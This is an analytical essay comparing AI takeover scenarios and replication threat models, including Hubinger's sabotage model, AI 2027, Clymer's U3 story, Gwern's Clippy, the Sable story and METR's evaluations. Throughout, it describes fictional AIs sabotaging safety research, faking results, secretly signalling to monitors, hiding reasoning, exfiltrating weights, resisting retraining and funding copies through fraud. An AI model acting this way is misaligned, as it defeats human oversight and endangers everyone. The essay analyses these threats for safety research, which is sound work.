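Agent-4 is already better than any human researcher when it starts to sabotage OpenBrain's work. In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued that a roughly human-level AI could do the decisive damage. He accepted that a much more intelligent model would probably carry out any takeover, but he expected things to have gone wrong earlier, around the time when AIs replace people in most alignment research.

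His main example is set at another fictional company named Magma. Its model runs machine learning experiments, and a person must approve each action. Training has given the model a misaligned goal, which it tries to pass on to its successors. When Magma asks it to label the features inside a neural network, it mislabels the ones related to its own deception. It writes traps to catch misaligned AIs, and it will later recognise these traps as its own work. It also adds bugs that make safety experiments look more successful than they were. Magma finds some of the bugs but takes them for ordinary mistakes.

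None of this requires superhuman intelligence. Hubinger thought the model would need to plan, understand its situation and avoid suspicion. Many copies of it would also have to follow the plan consistently, perhaps without communicating. He proposed testing for these abilities with a wargame in which a misaligned model tries to get a simulated company to deploy it or future models like it. The model could also win by stealing its own weights. Hubinger therefore treated escape as one possible result of sabotage, and his main example did not require it.

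Some readers doubted that such a plan would work. One commenter thought that Magma would probably catch the model, since a trusted weaker model could check its work. The same commenter doubted that the model could tell its own work from a fake that researchers had planted to test it. *AI 2027* partly supports the first point, because Agent-3 finds signs of sabotage. In the race ending, though, the company sees the signs and carries on, so detecting them doesn't help.

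Hubinger proposed that companies stop using such a model for everyday work until they could make a strong case that this use was safe. Another commenter called the restrictions "wildly unaffordable", and OpenBrain's leaders in the scenario would have agreed.

*AI 2027* places deliberate sabotage one generation later than Hubinger did. Agent-3, which is closer to his human-level model, tries in its way to align Agent-4 to the Spec. It fails because it can't reliably tell good alignment work from bad, and because nobody wants to give up much performance for safety. So Hubinger may be right about when the decisive mistake happens, even if the AI that makes it isn't attempting sabotage.

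### Later changes to the forecast

By January 2026 the AI 2027 team had pushed its forecast for autonomous AI coding back to the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. But in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, Kokotajlo brought his median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update from the group that year found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

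These changes don't affect the order of events. Agent-4 stays because it can build a loyal successor and has the most to gain at OpenBrain, and both reasons would still hold in 2030. A slower pace might matter a little, because people would have longer to catch a misaligned AI before its successor was ready.

The assumption that one company is far ahead matters more. Lifland told Filan that OpenAI seemed to have a large lead when the team began writing in early 2024, but that he now thinks a close race is more likely. Filan suggested that if three companies were level, an AI that captured one of them might influence only a third of the government. Lifland wasn't sure that this would make escape more attractive, because the other companies could use their own AIs to hunt for the escaped AI. But he thought the AI might have to escape if the other companies' AIs were aligned and could prove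 that it wasn't.

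## Clymer's 2025 story: growth inside, then escape

Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out. In his story, an AI called U3 becomes superintelligent on the computers of its developer, a fictional company called OpenEye. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* also becomes superintelligent on its developer's computers, but it stays at OpenBrain. U3 takes over OpenEye's datacenters and then also escapes, while its most capable versions keep working at OpenEye.

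The two stories aren't independent. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both co-wrote *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his. The three had discussed these scenarios but still put escape and capability growth in different orders, which suggests that their shared assumptions didn't determine the order.

### OpenEye improves U3

OpenEye trains U3 during 2025 by giving it thousands of programming and maths problems and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to correct answers. By October, U3 writes almost all the company's code. Soon it also starts most of the experiments, and staff skim perhaps one in a hundred of them.

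U3's goals become misaligned during the same period. It fakes results to earn more reward, and OpenEye spends several months training this out. OpenEye has also stopped making its models reason in English because their notes became unmanageable on complex tasks, and U3 reasons in strings of numbers that people mostly can't read. U3 starts with an ethical character learned from the internet, but training pushes it towards seeking reward, and long reflection on what "ethical" means changes its goals further. It hides these changes because training would punish it for revealing them.

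Clymer defended this step in the Cognitive Revolution episode. If each stretch of thinking carries a small chance of changing an AI's goals, and changed goals persist, an AI that thinks for long enough will probably end up with different goals. The argument works only if nothing pushes the goals back. Clymer accepted this, and said his main reason for optimism was that serious countermeasures would probably be fairly effective.

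U3 waits at first, because its main goal is to become more intelligent and OpenEye is already paying for that. Clymer measures U3's progress by how fast it does difficult research compared with human experts. It starts out like a top researcher working at 10 times human speed, and OpenEye has the equivalent of 1,000 copies of its best researcher. Within a few weeks, U3 finds improvements to its own design that bring it to 20 times human speed.

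A few weeks later, U3 reaches 100 times human speed. To get there, it runs huge numbers of small versions of itself to search for its weaknesses. A few enormous versions, each running on thousands of chips, write training data to correct those weaknesses. An AI that had escaped at 10 times human speed would have had to find those chips itself.

### Control of the company comes first

U3 is careful until March 2026, because a whistleblower who exposed it could cut off its growth. OpenEye tests it with fake rebellions, in which one copy of U3 misbehaves and the company checks whether the copies acting as monitors report it. These tests stop working once U3 can secretly signal to the monitors that a plot is real.

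U3 then hides software in OpenEye's code that gives it command of the datacenters, and of any new machine where engineers install that code. It estimates that people would need nearly six months to undo the damage if they found the software. It also plants evidence for a cover story. If caught, it will say that an outside attacker corrupted it, plead guilty and offer to help.

From this point, U3 decides what OpenEye's experiments appear to show. It makes promising methods for reading an AI's thoughts look useless and poor ones look like breakthroughs, which gives the company the reassurance it hoped for.

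All this happens before any copy of U3 leaves. In the podcast interview, Clymer said that humanity has already lost by this stage and that the ending is predictable. The internal takeover therefore decides the outcome of his story, and better protection of the weights would have come too late.

### The escape

One of U3's jobs at OpenEye is security. Israeli intelligence has stolen earlier models but not U3, because U3 has been reading the company's logs and closing the gaps it finds. Now U3 quietly stops this work and passes a compressed version of itself to an Israeli informant on the staff.

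Within months U3 is running in datacenters in Israel, China and Russia, where it again waits, builds trust and works its way into the countries' AI systems. It reaches the open internet from a cloud server that Russian hackers hastily set up to test it.

The copies on the internet earn money from remote jobs, financial trading and scams, and spend all of it on chips. After a few months they have the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in hidden clusters around the world, far fewer than OpenEye has in its own datacenters. They stay at that size to avoid attention.

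U3 keeps improving until it works at about 1,000 times the speed of human experts, at which point further software improvements become hard to find. Clymer doesn't say that the escaped copies contribute to this progress. He describes the versions at OpenEye as the escaped copies' bosses and as "even more superhuman".

### What U3 gains from copies outside

U3 uses its outside copies mainly to interact with the world. They do work that needs constant communication, such as trading and talking to people, while OpenEye's datacenters handle work that can wait. In the interview, Clymer described "a boss inside the data center" directing minions on the internet. The minions can join video calls, while the boss has far more computing power but has to send its orders out through disguised channels.

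They also give U3 freedom to act. Clymer writes that U3 can't wait for heads of state to put it in charge of their armies, or for chief executives to build the economy around it. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* waits for almost the same things. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed freedom to act among their reasons for doubting that an AI would stay, and Clymer's plot depends on it.

Influence over rival states is a less convincing benefit. Clymer says that U3 gains a hold on their AI supply chains, but he never shows the copies in Israel, China or Russia using it. U3 does plant false evidence in Beijing that China is about to invade Taiwan, but it does this through hacked government messaging apps and blackmailed aides. Its presence in those countries might still stop them from developing a rival with other goals. U3 already acts against rivals by breaking into datacenters that run competing AIs and replacing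 those AIs with imitations that share its goals, though it leaves the best-defended datacenters alone.

The copies are also insurance, though Clymer never names this as a motive. If OpenEye discovered U3 and replaced it, other versions would survive. They would be in a poor position, because the internet copies would share 10,000 chips and every government would be looking for them.

### Which later steps need an escape

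U3 next tries to weaken the countries that could fight back. It feeds false intelligence to the United States and China until each believes the other is about to attack, then fakes an order that starts a war. This takes hacking and impersonation, which a version of U3 confined to OpenEye's machines could probably manage if it could send messages out unnoticed.

The second step, a set of engineered pathogens, depends more on the outside copies. U3 uses money from its trading and remote jobs to set up biotechnology companies with real employees and boards. The employees think they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and the outside copies report the results to the versions at OpenEye. U3 also simulates many of the experiments, which takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so this step needs both the outside copies and the versions at OpenEye.

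Before releasing the pathogens, U3 prepares hidden industrial bases on every major continent, with their own batteries, AI hardware and manufacturing equipment. It couldn't set these up without escaping. Clymer doesn't say what happens to OpenEye's datacenters as the economy collapses, but they would presumably lose their staff and then their power, so an AI that existed only there would have destroyed itself by releasing the pathogens.

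U3 needs to escape largely because it attacks so early. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* also kills almost everyone with biological weapons, but by then people have spent two years helping AIs build robot factories. U3 attacks within months, when humans still outnumber robots by about a million to one, so it has to build a small economy of its own in secret and keep some of its hardware there.

Some of Clymer's dates are inconsistent, though the order of events is still clear. For example, the war starts in July 2026, but the pathogens that appear two weeks later are dated June.

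### Why leaving costs U3 so little

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that Agent-4 would stay partly because somebody would eventually notice an escape. Clymer makes that risk small in several ways.

By the time U3 escapes, OpenEye's monitoring has already failed. U3 controls what the staff see and is responsible for guarding its own weights. An earlier version would have had to get past working monitors and a security system it didn't run.

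If OpenEye found U3 on an Israeli or Russian server, it might also mistake the escape for another theft, because foreign spies have already stolen its models. If the company did suspect U3 itself, the model could use the story it has prepared about an outside attacker.

This might not be enough in practice. Clymer said in the interview that the public would react much more strongly to a real event than to general warnings. His example was a whistleblower revealing that AI agents had compromised a company's entire research cluster and that the company had needed to clean it up. OpenEye's staff would find roughly the same thing. The story's only whistleblower produces a vaguer headline about an uncontrollable "godlike AI", and some readers dismiss it as a conspiracy theory.

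Competition makes discovery even less dangerous for the AI. OpenEye's closest American rivals are four months behind it and its Chinese rival is seven months behind, so a six-month clean-up would erase its lead over the American companies and most of its lead over the Chinese one. Clymer said this gave the AI "hard power" over the company, because he doubted that anyone would accept such a delay. When a competing AI called Claudius correctly accuses U3 of being misaligned, officials discount the warning because they assume that companies in second place will say anything to slow down the leader.

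The close race also explains U3's hurry. Clymer said that every day raises the chance that OpenEye will find U3 out and replace it, or that another company's AI will catch up. If rivals were two years behind, OpenEye could shut everything down for six months and still be ahead, so an escape would be riskier for U3. It would also be less useful, since U3 could wait for people to hand over power. A late escape therefore looks better in a close race.

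The decision to give U3 to three governments is the hardest step to believe. U3 has spent months corrupting OpenEye's safety research, but it has no similar control over researchers in Israel, China or Russia when it arrives. They could test it with tools it hasn't corrupted, or train it to serve different goals and create the kind of rival it fears. In Clymer's story, U3 repeats its earlier strategy and succeeds in all three countries. A single failure could have given a hostile government proof that OpenEye's model was misaligned, and a good reason to publish that proof.

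### A nightmare rather than a forecast

Clymer calls his story his worst nightmare rather than a prediction, and says he doesn't expect AI to progress so fast or be so hard to control. In the interview he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40 percent, and the chance of broadly human-competitive AI within a year at around 30 percent. He said that if both happened, he imagined events would go roughly as they do in the story. So the order of events is closer to what he expects than the dates are, at least if progress is very fast.

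He is less confident about the details. Just after U3 escapes, he interrupts the story to say that writing it had become difficult. He was 22, hadn't studied biology seriously since high school, and was trying to invent a superintelligence's plans. He could have declared that U3 wins, but he wanted to see how it might happen, so he continued, but warned that his guesses were "probably wildly off".

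Clymer also asks readers who think the experiments would take too long, or that governments would respond better, to remember how much cleverer U3 is than a blogger. This is a fair reply to the claim that a takeover is impossible, but it can't support this particular plan, because it would apply equally well to any other.

The comments under the story are mostly about this later part. One reader argued that a sudden extreme pandemic would turn the public against AI, and that enraged people would destroy it. The reader also thought the surviving 3 percent of humanity couldn't keep the necessary industry running. Public anger would be a reason for U3 to have left, since people would presumably attack the large datacenters first. Clymer answers the second objection with the bases, which U3 stocks in advance and staffs with people it has vaccinated.

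A more serious challenge to the order comes from Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, whom Clymer also thanks. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded the same month, Greenblatt said that perhaps the most plausible takeover story was one in which humans give the AIs everything they need. In that story, the AIs secure their position and sabotage alignment research, as U3 does in the first half of Clymer's story, but then do useful work and avoid anything aggressive.

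Greenblatt also described a route much like U3's, in which an AI escapes, coordinates with a copy inside the company and builds an independent industrial base. He thought AIs might move early if they were impatient, or if they worried about other AIs or about humans regaining control. Clymer gives U3 both worries, without which it would have little reason to leave a company it already controls.

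## Stories in which the AI escapes first and grows outside

In three stories, the AI escapes while its developer could still switch it off and while it still has much capability to gain. Clymer's U3, by contrast, already controls OpenEye when it leaves. Clippy, in Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, grows within a week on hijacked devices. Sable, in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), delays growing for three years and takes over the world in the meantime. ALICE, in Gabriel Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (2023), may want to grow, but the story ends before it can.

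### The jump before Clippy's escape

Branwen set out to imagine a sudden takeoff using only effects that AI researchers already knew about in 2022. The story begins at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, where a researcher needs extra results to satisfy a reviewer. He starts another run of an experiment called HQU and goes out to the bars. HQU uses evolutionary search, which tests many AI designs on simulated tasks and gives more computing power to those that earn the most reward. The run is too small to fall under an international reporting rule that requires a month's notice and approval from an ethics board.

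At three in the morning, HQU's abilities jump. It acquires a concept of itself as an agent in the world and realises that its reward is just software running on a computer like its own. Nobody is watching the logs, and the jump appears in them only as a small bump.

HQU then reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips. HQU has learned to predict text partly by working out what is really going on, and it begins to consider whether it is Clippy. It first puts the chance at 0.001 percent. But Clippy could seize the computers that hold its reward and set the reward as high as it liked, and that reward would be so large that even a tiny chance of being Clippy affects HQU's choices. Each Clippy-like choice then gives HQU more evidence that it is Clippy.

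Some capability growth comes before the escape, and the escape depends on it. After the jump, HQU programs about as well as a very good human, and it is a small model by MoogleBook's standards. "Escape first" is still a fair description of this story because nearly everything that makes HQU a danger to humanity happens after it escapes.

The jump is a lot to accept. One reader asked why slightly weaker models, which must have been running in enormous numbers in the same world, hadn't already taken over. In the story, Branwen explains the jump mostly as luck. Researchers had expected such a breakthrough to need models at least 100 times larger than the largest in existence, and this run happened to go unusually well. But he also mentions research from another division of the company, which found that such jumps can happen much more easily than people thought. If that is true, it is harder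 to explain why the weaker models hadn't taken over first.

### From one server to a billion devices

MoogleBook gives the run live internet access because saved copies of websites go stale and the company wants AIs that can use real ones. HQU finds a badly written web form and uses SQL injection, a standard attack that slips database commands into such a form. It then copies its weights, about 50 terabytes, to the server behind the website. The alarms that should detect exfiltration don't go off. The escape requires only the skill of a competent hacker and a developer that has left a connection open.

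Clippy doesn't know whether anybody has noticed. Its best plan is to hide for years if nobody has, but hiding would be fatal if somebody has, because it has only one copy. It decides to hurry, which Branwen calls the biggest mistake it ever makes. *AI 2027* says the risk of discovery would discourage an AI from leaving. Clippy leaves anyway, and the same risk then makes it act much more aggressively than it needs to.

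| Day | Computing power | What Clippy does |
|---|---|---|
| Night of the escape | One cloud server | Starts copying itself with standard hacking tools |
| Friday | A modest number of hacked machines | Robs a new cryptocurrency |
| Saturday | Cloud computers bought with the money | Gets round spending limits by faking faces on video calls |
| Sunday | Over 100 times more than before, then about a billion devices | Searches for software flaws and finds one in Linux |
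| Monday | About a billion devices | Attacks its opponents and practises in simulations |
| Tuesday | The same devices and a private supercomputer | Begins training Clippy2 |
| Thursday | The same | Finishes Clippy2 |

Clippy finds a mathematical flaw in the cryptocurrency that lets it create coins undetected, and makes several hundred million dollars. By Sunday it is spending $50 million an hour on cloud computers. The computers are too varied and too poorly connected to train a new model from scratch, so Clippy uses them to try out many possible plans and check large amounts of code. This makes it much better at finding flaws, though the underlying model stays the same.

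The search finds a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on a huge number of internet-connected devices. Clippy ignores most and keeps about a billion with enough processing power to be useful.

This part of the plot is well constructed because each theft needs only the abilities and money that Clippy already has. It is fragile at the start, though, since the story would have ended if the owner of the first server had wiped the machine that night.

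### Training Clippy2

Most of the capability growth comes from Clippy2, a far larger model that Clippy trains from scratch. Branwen acknowledges that people would normally shut down even the largest network of hijacked machines before it could finish training such a model. But within about two days of taking over the devices, Clippy discovers a better training method that cuts the time needed from decades to days.

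The story includes an estimate of the computing power involved. HQU ran for one day on 4,096 specialised chips, each equivalent to at least eight ordinary devices, for a total of about 33,000 device-days. Clippy can spare half of its billion devices for research, which provides 3.5 billion device-days over seven days, or roughly 100,000 times as much as HQU's run. The largest training runs before the escape were about 100 times the size of HQU's, so Clippy has around 1,000 times the computing power of any of them.

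Seven days is generous, since Clippy takes over the devices on Sunday and finishes Clippy2 on Thursday. Four days would give a factor of about 60,000, which hardly changes the conclusion. The estimate also counts a device on a home internet connection as a fixed fraction of a datacenter chip, and that assumption matters much more. Branwen mentions that the devices take several hours per batch to swap updates, but the plot depends on the separate question of whether scattered machines can train a frontier model at all.

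Clippy was mainly good at finding software bugs, so it was still worse than human experts in many fields when it took control of a billion devices. Clippy2, which came later, matches the best humans at almost everything and beats them at most things.

### Why nobody stops Clippy

Humans fail to stop Clippy mostly because it acts so quickly. Its worm spreads across the internet in 15 minutes and looks like ordinary ransomware. When security researchers start to examine the worm, Clippy floods them with online arguments and gets them fired by posting forged messages in their names.

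The US government has a much larger AI called LevAIthan, which recognises the danger. Its designers have made it safe by dividing it into many parts that are each less intelligent than a person, and having people check the messages between them, but this also makes it slow. When LevAIthan tells the staff to shut things down, they rerun the analysis and check it before bothering their superiors. Meanwhile, Clippy destroys the building with hacked drones.

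On Wednesday a few people realise what the worm is. Parts of the internet begin to disconnect on Thursday, the day Clippy2 is ready, but this harms law-abiding companies more than it harms Clippy. The humans respond in about five days, which is quick for a problem nobody has seen before, but Clippy needs less than a week. The humans might well have won if training Clippy2 had taken a month.

### Sable's night on 200,000 GPUs

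Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI takeover for many years, and Soares is its president. Their fictional company, Galvanic, is much more careful than MoogleBook. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares gave it safeguards such as AI supervisors and traps so that readers wouldn't think Sable won only because the two were cynical about AI companies.

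When the story opens, Galvanic has just finished training Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable differs from earlier models in that it has a long-term memory like a person's, reasons in strings of numbers, and performs better when it runs on more machines at once. Galvanic tests Sable for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. The test is a set of hard maths problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when the book came out.

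AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's calculation that Sable produces more than a trillion vectors, the lists of numbers it thinks in. If each vector were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

Sable uses about 13,000 lines of thought for the maths and the rest to learn and to improve how it thinks, which nobody asked it to do. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* explains that training has given it drives to gain knowledge and skill, to test the limits of every problem and to avoid wasting anything scarce. An hour into the run, its way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer recognise thoughts about escape.

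Sable can't reach the internet, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day, using the reasoning behind its answers. So while it solves some of the easier problems, it keeps repeating thoughts that it wants future copies to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to, because that would attract too much attention. Galvanic's engineers are pleased with the results and unknowingly train Sable's plan into the model. They release it to corporate customers a few days later.

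### How Sable gets out and spreads

Once Sable is running on the customers' networks, its copies begin to work together. They steal the model's weights, an eight-terabyte file, from Galvanic. The theft might involve corporate spies, a break-in, or data hidden inside legitimate file transfers. Sable then gets 2,000 GPUs, perhaps by stealing cryptocurrency or blackmailing people, and runs an unmonitored central copy on them.

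When Sable escapes, it can already prove theorems that mathematicians can't and deceive a careful developer, and it soon breaks back into Galvanic. But it isn't a superintelligence, and it now has one percent of the chips it used on its first night. Sable thinks better with more chips. If that relationship holds, the central copy on the stolen GPUs is less capable than Sable was during the maths test.

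Galvanic, Sable's developer, is about to release Sable-mini, a smaller version for the public. According to SuperSummary, the escaped Sable breaks in, replaces the new model's weights with its own design and alters the logs. This gets Galvanic to distribute Sable around the world, while Galvanic and its customers pay for the chips.

Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, run scams and take remote jobs. After three more months, Sable's main worry is that another company will build a rival, so it ruins competitors' training runs, stirs up scandals and introduces subtle flaws into chips. It can't reach some military AI labs because their computers aren't connected to outside networks.

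Sable responds with a virus that seems like a mild cold but gives people twelve kinds of cancer about a month later. Sable-mini can design a cure for each patient, so governments and companies devote every GPU in the world to running it. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots begin to replace the missing workers.

People don't stop Sable because at first they don't know it has escaped, and later they depend on it for treatment. Like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, Sable gains control mainly because frightened people keep giving it more to do, though Sable itself creates the emergency that frightens them.

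### Why Sable waits three years to improve itself

Sable tries to improve itself soon after escaping but faces its own alignment problem. More training would change its goals, and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand without changing them. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that risks like this may give many AIs reason to avoid self-improvement.

Sable uses Galvanic's training to spread its plan and later refuses to train itself. These choices are fairly consistent. Galvanic was going to train the model anyway, so Sable could only decide whether to influence the result. Planting a few thoughts is also a smaller change than creating a more intelligent mind.

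Sable makes one limited improvement before the breakthrough. It builds a version of itself that is better at biomedicine but cut down so that it follows orders, and uses that version to design the virus. This gives Sable the ability it needs without creating a general intelligence that might turn against it.

Three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable comes to understand its own thinking completely. It can then write a more intelligent version of itself with the same memories and preferences, and that version can do the same. Sable soon becomes a superintelligence and develops molecular machines that make human technology obsolete.

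Agent-4 solves the same problem in almost the same way, but with OpenBrain's resources it needs only a couple of months. The comparison favours staying, at least for an AI that wants to become more intelligent quickly. It isn't strong evidence, though, because the time the breakthrough takes is invented in both stories.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they slowed Sable down to make events comprehensible. They call it "entirely plausible" that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, after which it might have become a superintelligence straight away. The growth would then have happened inside the company, so they evidently don't think their general argument depends on the AI escaping before it grows. According to SuperSummary, the book's coda presents only the ending, in which humanity loses to a superintelligence,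 as a prediction.

Sable does escape first, but it couldn't have done so without the large gain in capability from its overnight run. It becomes a superintelligence well after the escape, when humans have already lost control. Sable therefore wins without growing much outside, whereas Clippy wins because of its growth there. Keeping an escaped AI away from the computers it would need to train a successor might stop Clippy, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an AI like Sable.

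### The dispute over Sable's sudden jump

Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. Among other criticisms, *More Was Possible* argues that the book relies on "fast takeoff", a rapid rise from below human intelligence to far above it, but spends only two sentences of the introduction on the idea. AI had improved fairly predictably, and people had spent years with models of middling intelligence that they could study. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments didn't depend on fast takeoff. She disagreed, because without some sudden break she couldn't see why every attempt to make AI safe had to fail.

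Max Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that Sable doesn't go through anything like an intelligence explosion until it controls the planet. The story was written this way to show that a takeover doesn't require one. He added that fast growth needn't be unpredictable, since *AI 2027* extrapolated existing trends and still arrived at an explosion.

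In the comments, Collier accepted that her wording had been too strong, but she kept a narrower version of the objection. Overnight, Sable gains the ability and desire to escape, and within months it has carried out a plan to take over the world. She thought this was a radical break from earlier models even if it wasn't an intelligence explosion.

Another reader replied that the difference was only of degree, because earlier versions of Sable had probably had similar thoughts but hadn't been clever enough to act on them, and Galvanic's engineers had added several plausible technical advances. Collier answered that no existing AI could deliberately edit itself during training to become a better reasoner. She also thought people might have learned enough from earlier failures to contain Sable if its behaviour was just a stronger form of what they had already seen.

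Harms is right about where the intelligence explosion comes in the story, but Collier's narrower objection still matters for the order of events. If Sable had improved gradually, weaker versions would probably have tried to escape earlier and less skilfully. Galvanic might have caught one, or one might have got out and achieved little. Sable's overnight jump lets the story skip this period. Clippy's jump does the same, and both stories would be harder to write without these jumps.

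Another reviewer complained that Sable's ability to think better on more machines was an invented technology that conveniently let one AI pull ahead of everyone else. Harms compared it to real breakthroughs in AI, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and said the argument would hold without it. AI in Context, a video project by 80,000 Hours, removed it in a retelling where Sable runs as many separate copies, reasons in text and adjusts its own weights directly. A similar plot can therefore work with something closer to current AI, though this doesn't show that such an AI would be likely to win. The change also makes it less clear why Sable would be afraid of training itself later.

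Collier also doubted the virus. Biologists had told her that such a design would need many rounds of real experiments, which take a long time to set up. In the book, Sable can run experiments because it bribes researchers, funds foreign labs and promotes robotic ones, but a few months may still be too short. This objection concerns the takeover more than the later growth, but if the virus failed, Sable would lose its main way of getting the world's computers and would probably have to keep hiding while other companies built more capable AIs.

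### ALICE and a public escape

Mukobi published his story in December 2023 and reposted it in February 2024. It is a quick sketch of how human-level AI might arrive by January 2025, and he expected most of its guesses to be wrong. No such escape had happened by then. The story is still useful here because the AI in it can't rely on secrecy.

A visitor tells the director of a new federal institute how AI became so capable so quickly. Companies collected huge amounts of new data, including YouTube videos and conversations recorded by home assistants, and researchers found a way to enlarge an existing model without retraining it completely. All this growth happened at the developers, before ALICE escaped from Google DeepMind.

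People notice ALICE's escape at once. ALICE has to get past the security of one of the world's largest technology companies, but it doesn't need Clippy's ability to hide. If it is making demands of the US president because it needs more computing power, escaping hasn't given it what it needs to grow, and it has to bargain with people who know what it is and could refuse. Its story belongs in the same category as Clippy's only if somebody gives in or it gets the computing power some other way.

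Mukobi commented that he thought the story showed that coordination, governance and security matter more than interpretability when AI arrives very soon. That fits the plot, in which the AI's remaining growth depends on whether governments and owners of large datacenters refuse to supply computing power.

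## Replication threat models: escape without much growth

Since 2023, evaluators have treated autonomous replication as a danger in its own right. The harm would come from a large number of AIs that nobody can switch off, even if none became more capable after escaping.

### ARC Evals's tests in 2023

ARC Evals, which later became METR, built an early set of tests for this danger. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". "Adaptation" means the AI can also improve itself and change its approach when something isn't working.

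The definition deliberately leaves out escape. Weights can leak or be stolen, and then the AI starts outside without having done anything to get there. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a measure that would still be useful in that case. They did worry about growth, though, because they thought thousands or millions of copies with years to run might fine-tune themselves and possibly train more advanced successors.

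They tested four agents, three using versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one using Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Each agent could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and delegate work to copies of themselves. All twelve tasks were easier than surviving in the real world. The simplest was to find a password in a computer's files, and one of the hardest was to trick a real student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university login.

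The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts. All four agents found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election result on Wikipedia and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks. These included setting up a small open-source language model on a rented server, which was probably the closest of the twelve tasks to replication.

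Some failures were quite basic. One agent researched a different person with the student's name, made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. Another had to make sure the program controlling it would restart after a crash. It issued a command that would have shut down both that program and itself if the program hadn't been a dummy.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but that the tests couldn't rule it out for the next generation of models. The released GPT-4 had already done better than an earlier version, although OpenAI hadn't trained it for anything like replication in between. The researchers were right to be cautious, and the 2023 scores are now useful mainly as a baseline for later progress.

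### METR's numbers

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes how rogue AIs could become numerous. It begins with a model's weights getting out because someone steals them, the model exfiltrates itself, or the developer releases them for anyone to download. After a theft or release, a rogue AI appears only if somebody runs a copy and gives up or accidentally loses control of it.

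The AIs would then need an income. One source METR considered was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and persuade a company to send them money. METR estimated that rogue AIs with 5 percent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

In METR's scenario, escaped AIs would spend their money on computers. They might find it harder to buy advanced chips because an AI isn't a legal person. METR thought they could probably get past basic identity checks by using shell companies, or else buy gaming graphics cards from ordinary shops. It estimated that these cards made up about 10 percent of the computing power then available for running AI models.

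*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting two H100 chips at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, $300 million a year would keep roughly 10,000 H100s running all the time. U3's internet copies stop expanding at the same size in Clymer's story. A mid-sized open model needs two H100s, so the AIs could run about 5,000 installations, each handling several tasks at once. METR saw no decisive barrier to a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Doing the work of millions would take more than $300 million a year, or models that are much cheaper to run.

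Such a population would be hard to shut down. METR imagined the AIs spreading over many small clusters of computers. After talking to specialists, it concluded that AIs could probably hide most of these clusters if they used known anonymity tools competently. Authorities would have to find every cluster, because any surviving AIs could earn more money and rebuild the population.

The assumed income is the weakest part of this argument. METR assumed the 5 percent share to see what would follow, and rogue AIs would have to win that share from human criminals, who could use the same models and wouldn't have to hide their existence. Fraud on that scale would also give companies a good reason to change how they confirm payments. But the AIs wouldn't depend on one kind of fraud, and they might also do some legitimate remote work.

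In METR's sequence, the rogue AIs spend their money only on more copies of themselves, while frontier companies keep improving their models. A rogue population that did not improve would gradually fall behind the AIs people were using to hunt it.

A rogue AI might keep up by switching to newer models as developers released them. In a few of the 2026 tests by Air and colleagues, agents realized the weights they were supposed to copy were on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there instead. A rogue AI could presumably download a better model in the same way, though the capability growth would still have happened at a developer. The rogue AI would then face the same problem as Agent-4 and Sable, because the new model might not share its goals.

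A population of self-replicating AIs could do a lot of harm without being especially clever. Kinniment and colleagues mentioned ransomware, blackmail and paying people to commit crimes, all of which do more harm when more copies are involved. An AI that survives for years can also wait for an opportunity.

### Why replication lost its threshold

Some AI companies publish thresholds, levels of AI ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication but still considered a dedicated replication threshold a lower priority.

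There is a reasonable case for this. A model can't replicate if its weights stay secure, and developers have other reasons to secure them. An AI that could run a hidden international business would also be very good at programming and hacking, so tests for other dangers would probably flag it at about the same time or earlier. One company's threshold also can't stop a model that another company has already released from replicating.

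Anthropic and OpenAI also gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a threshold for stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds entirely in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

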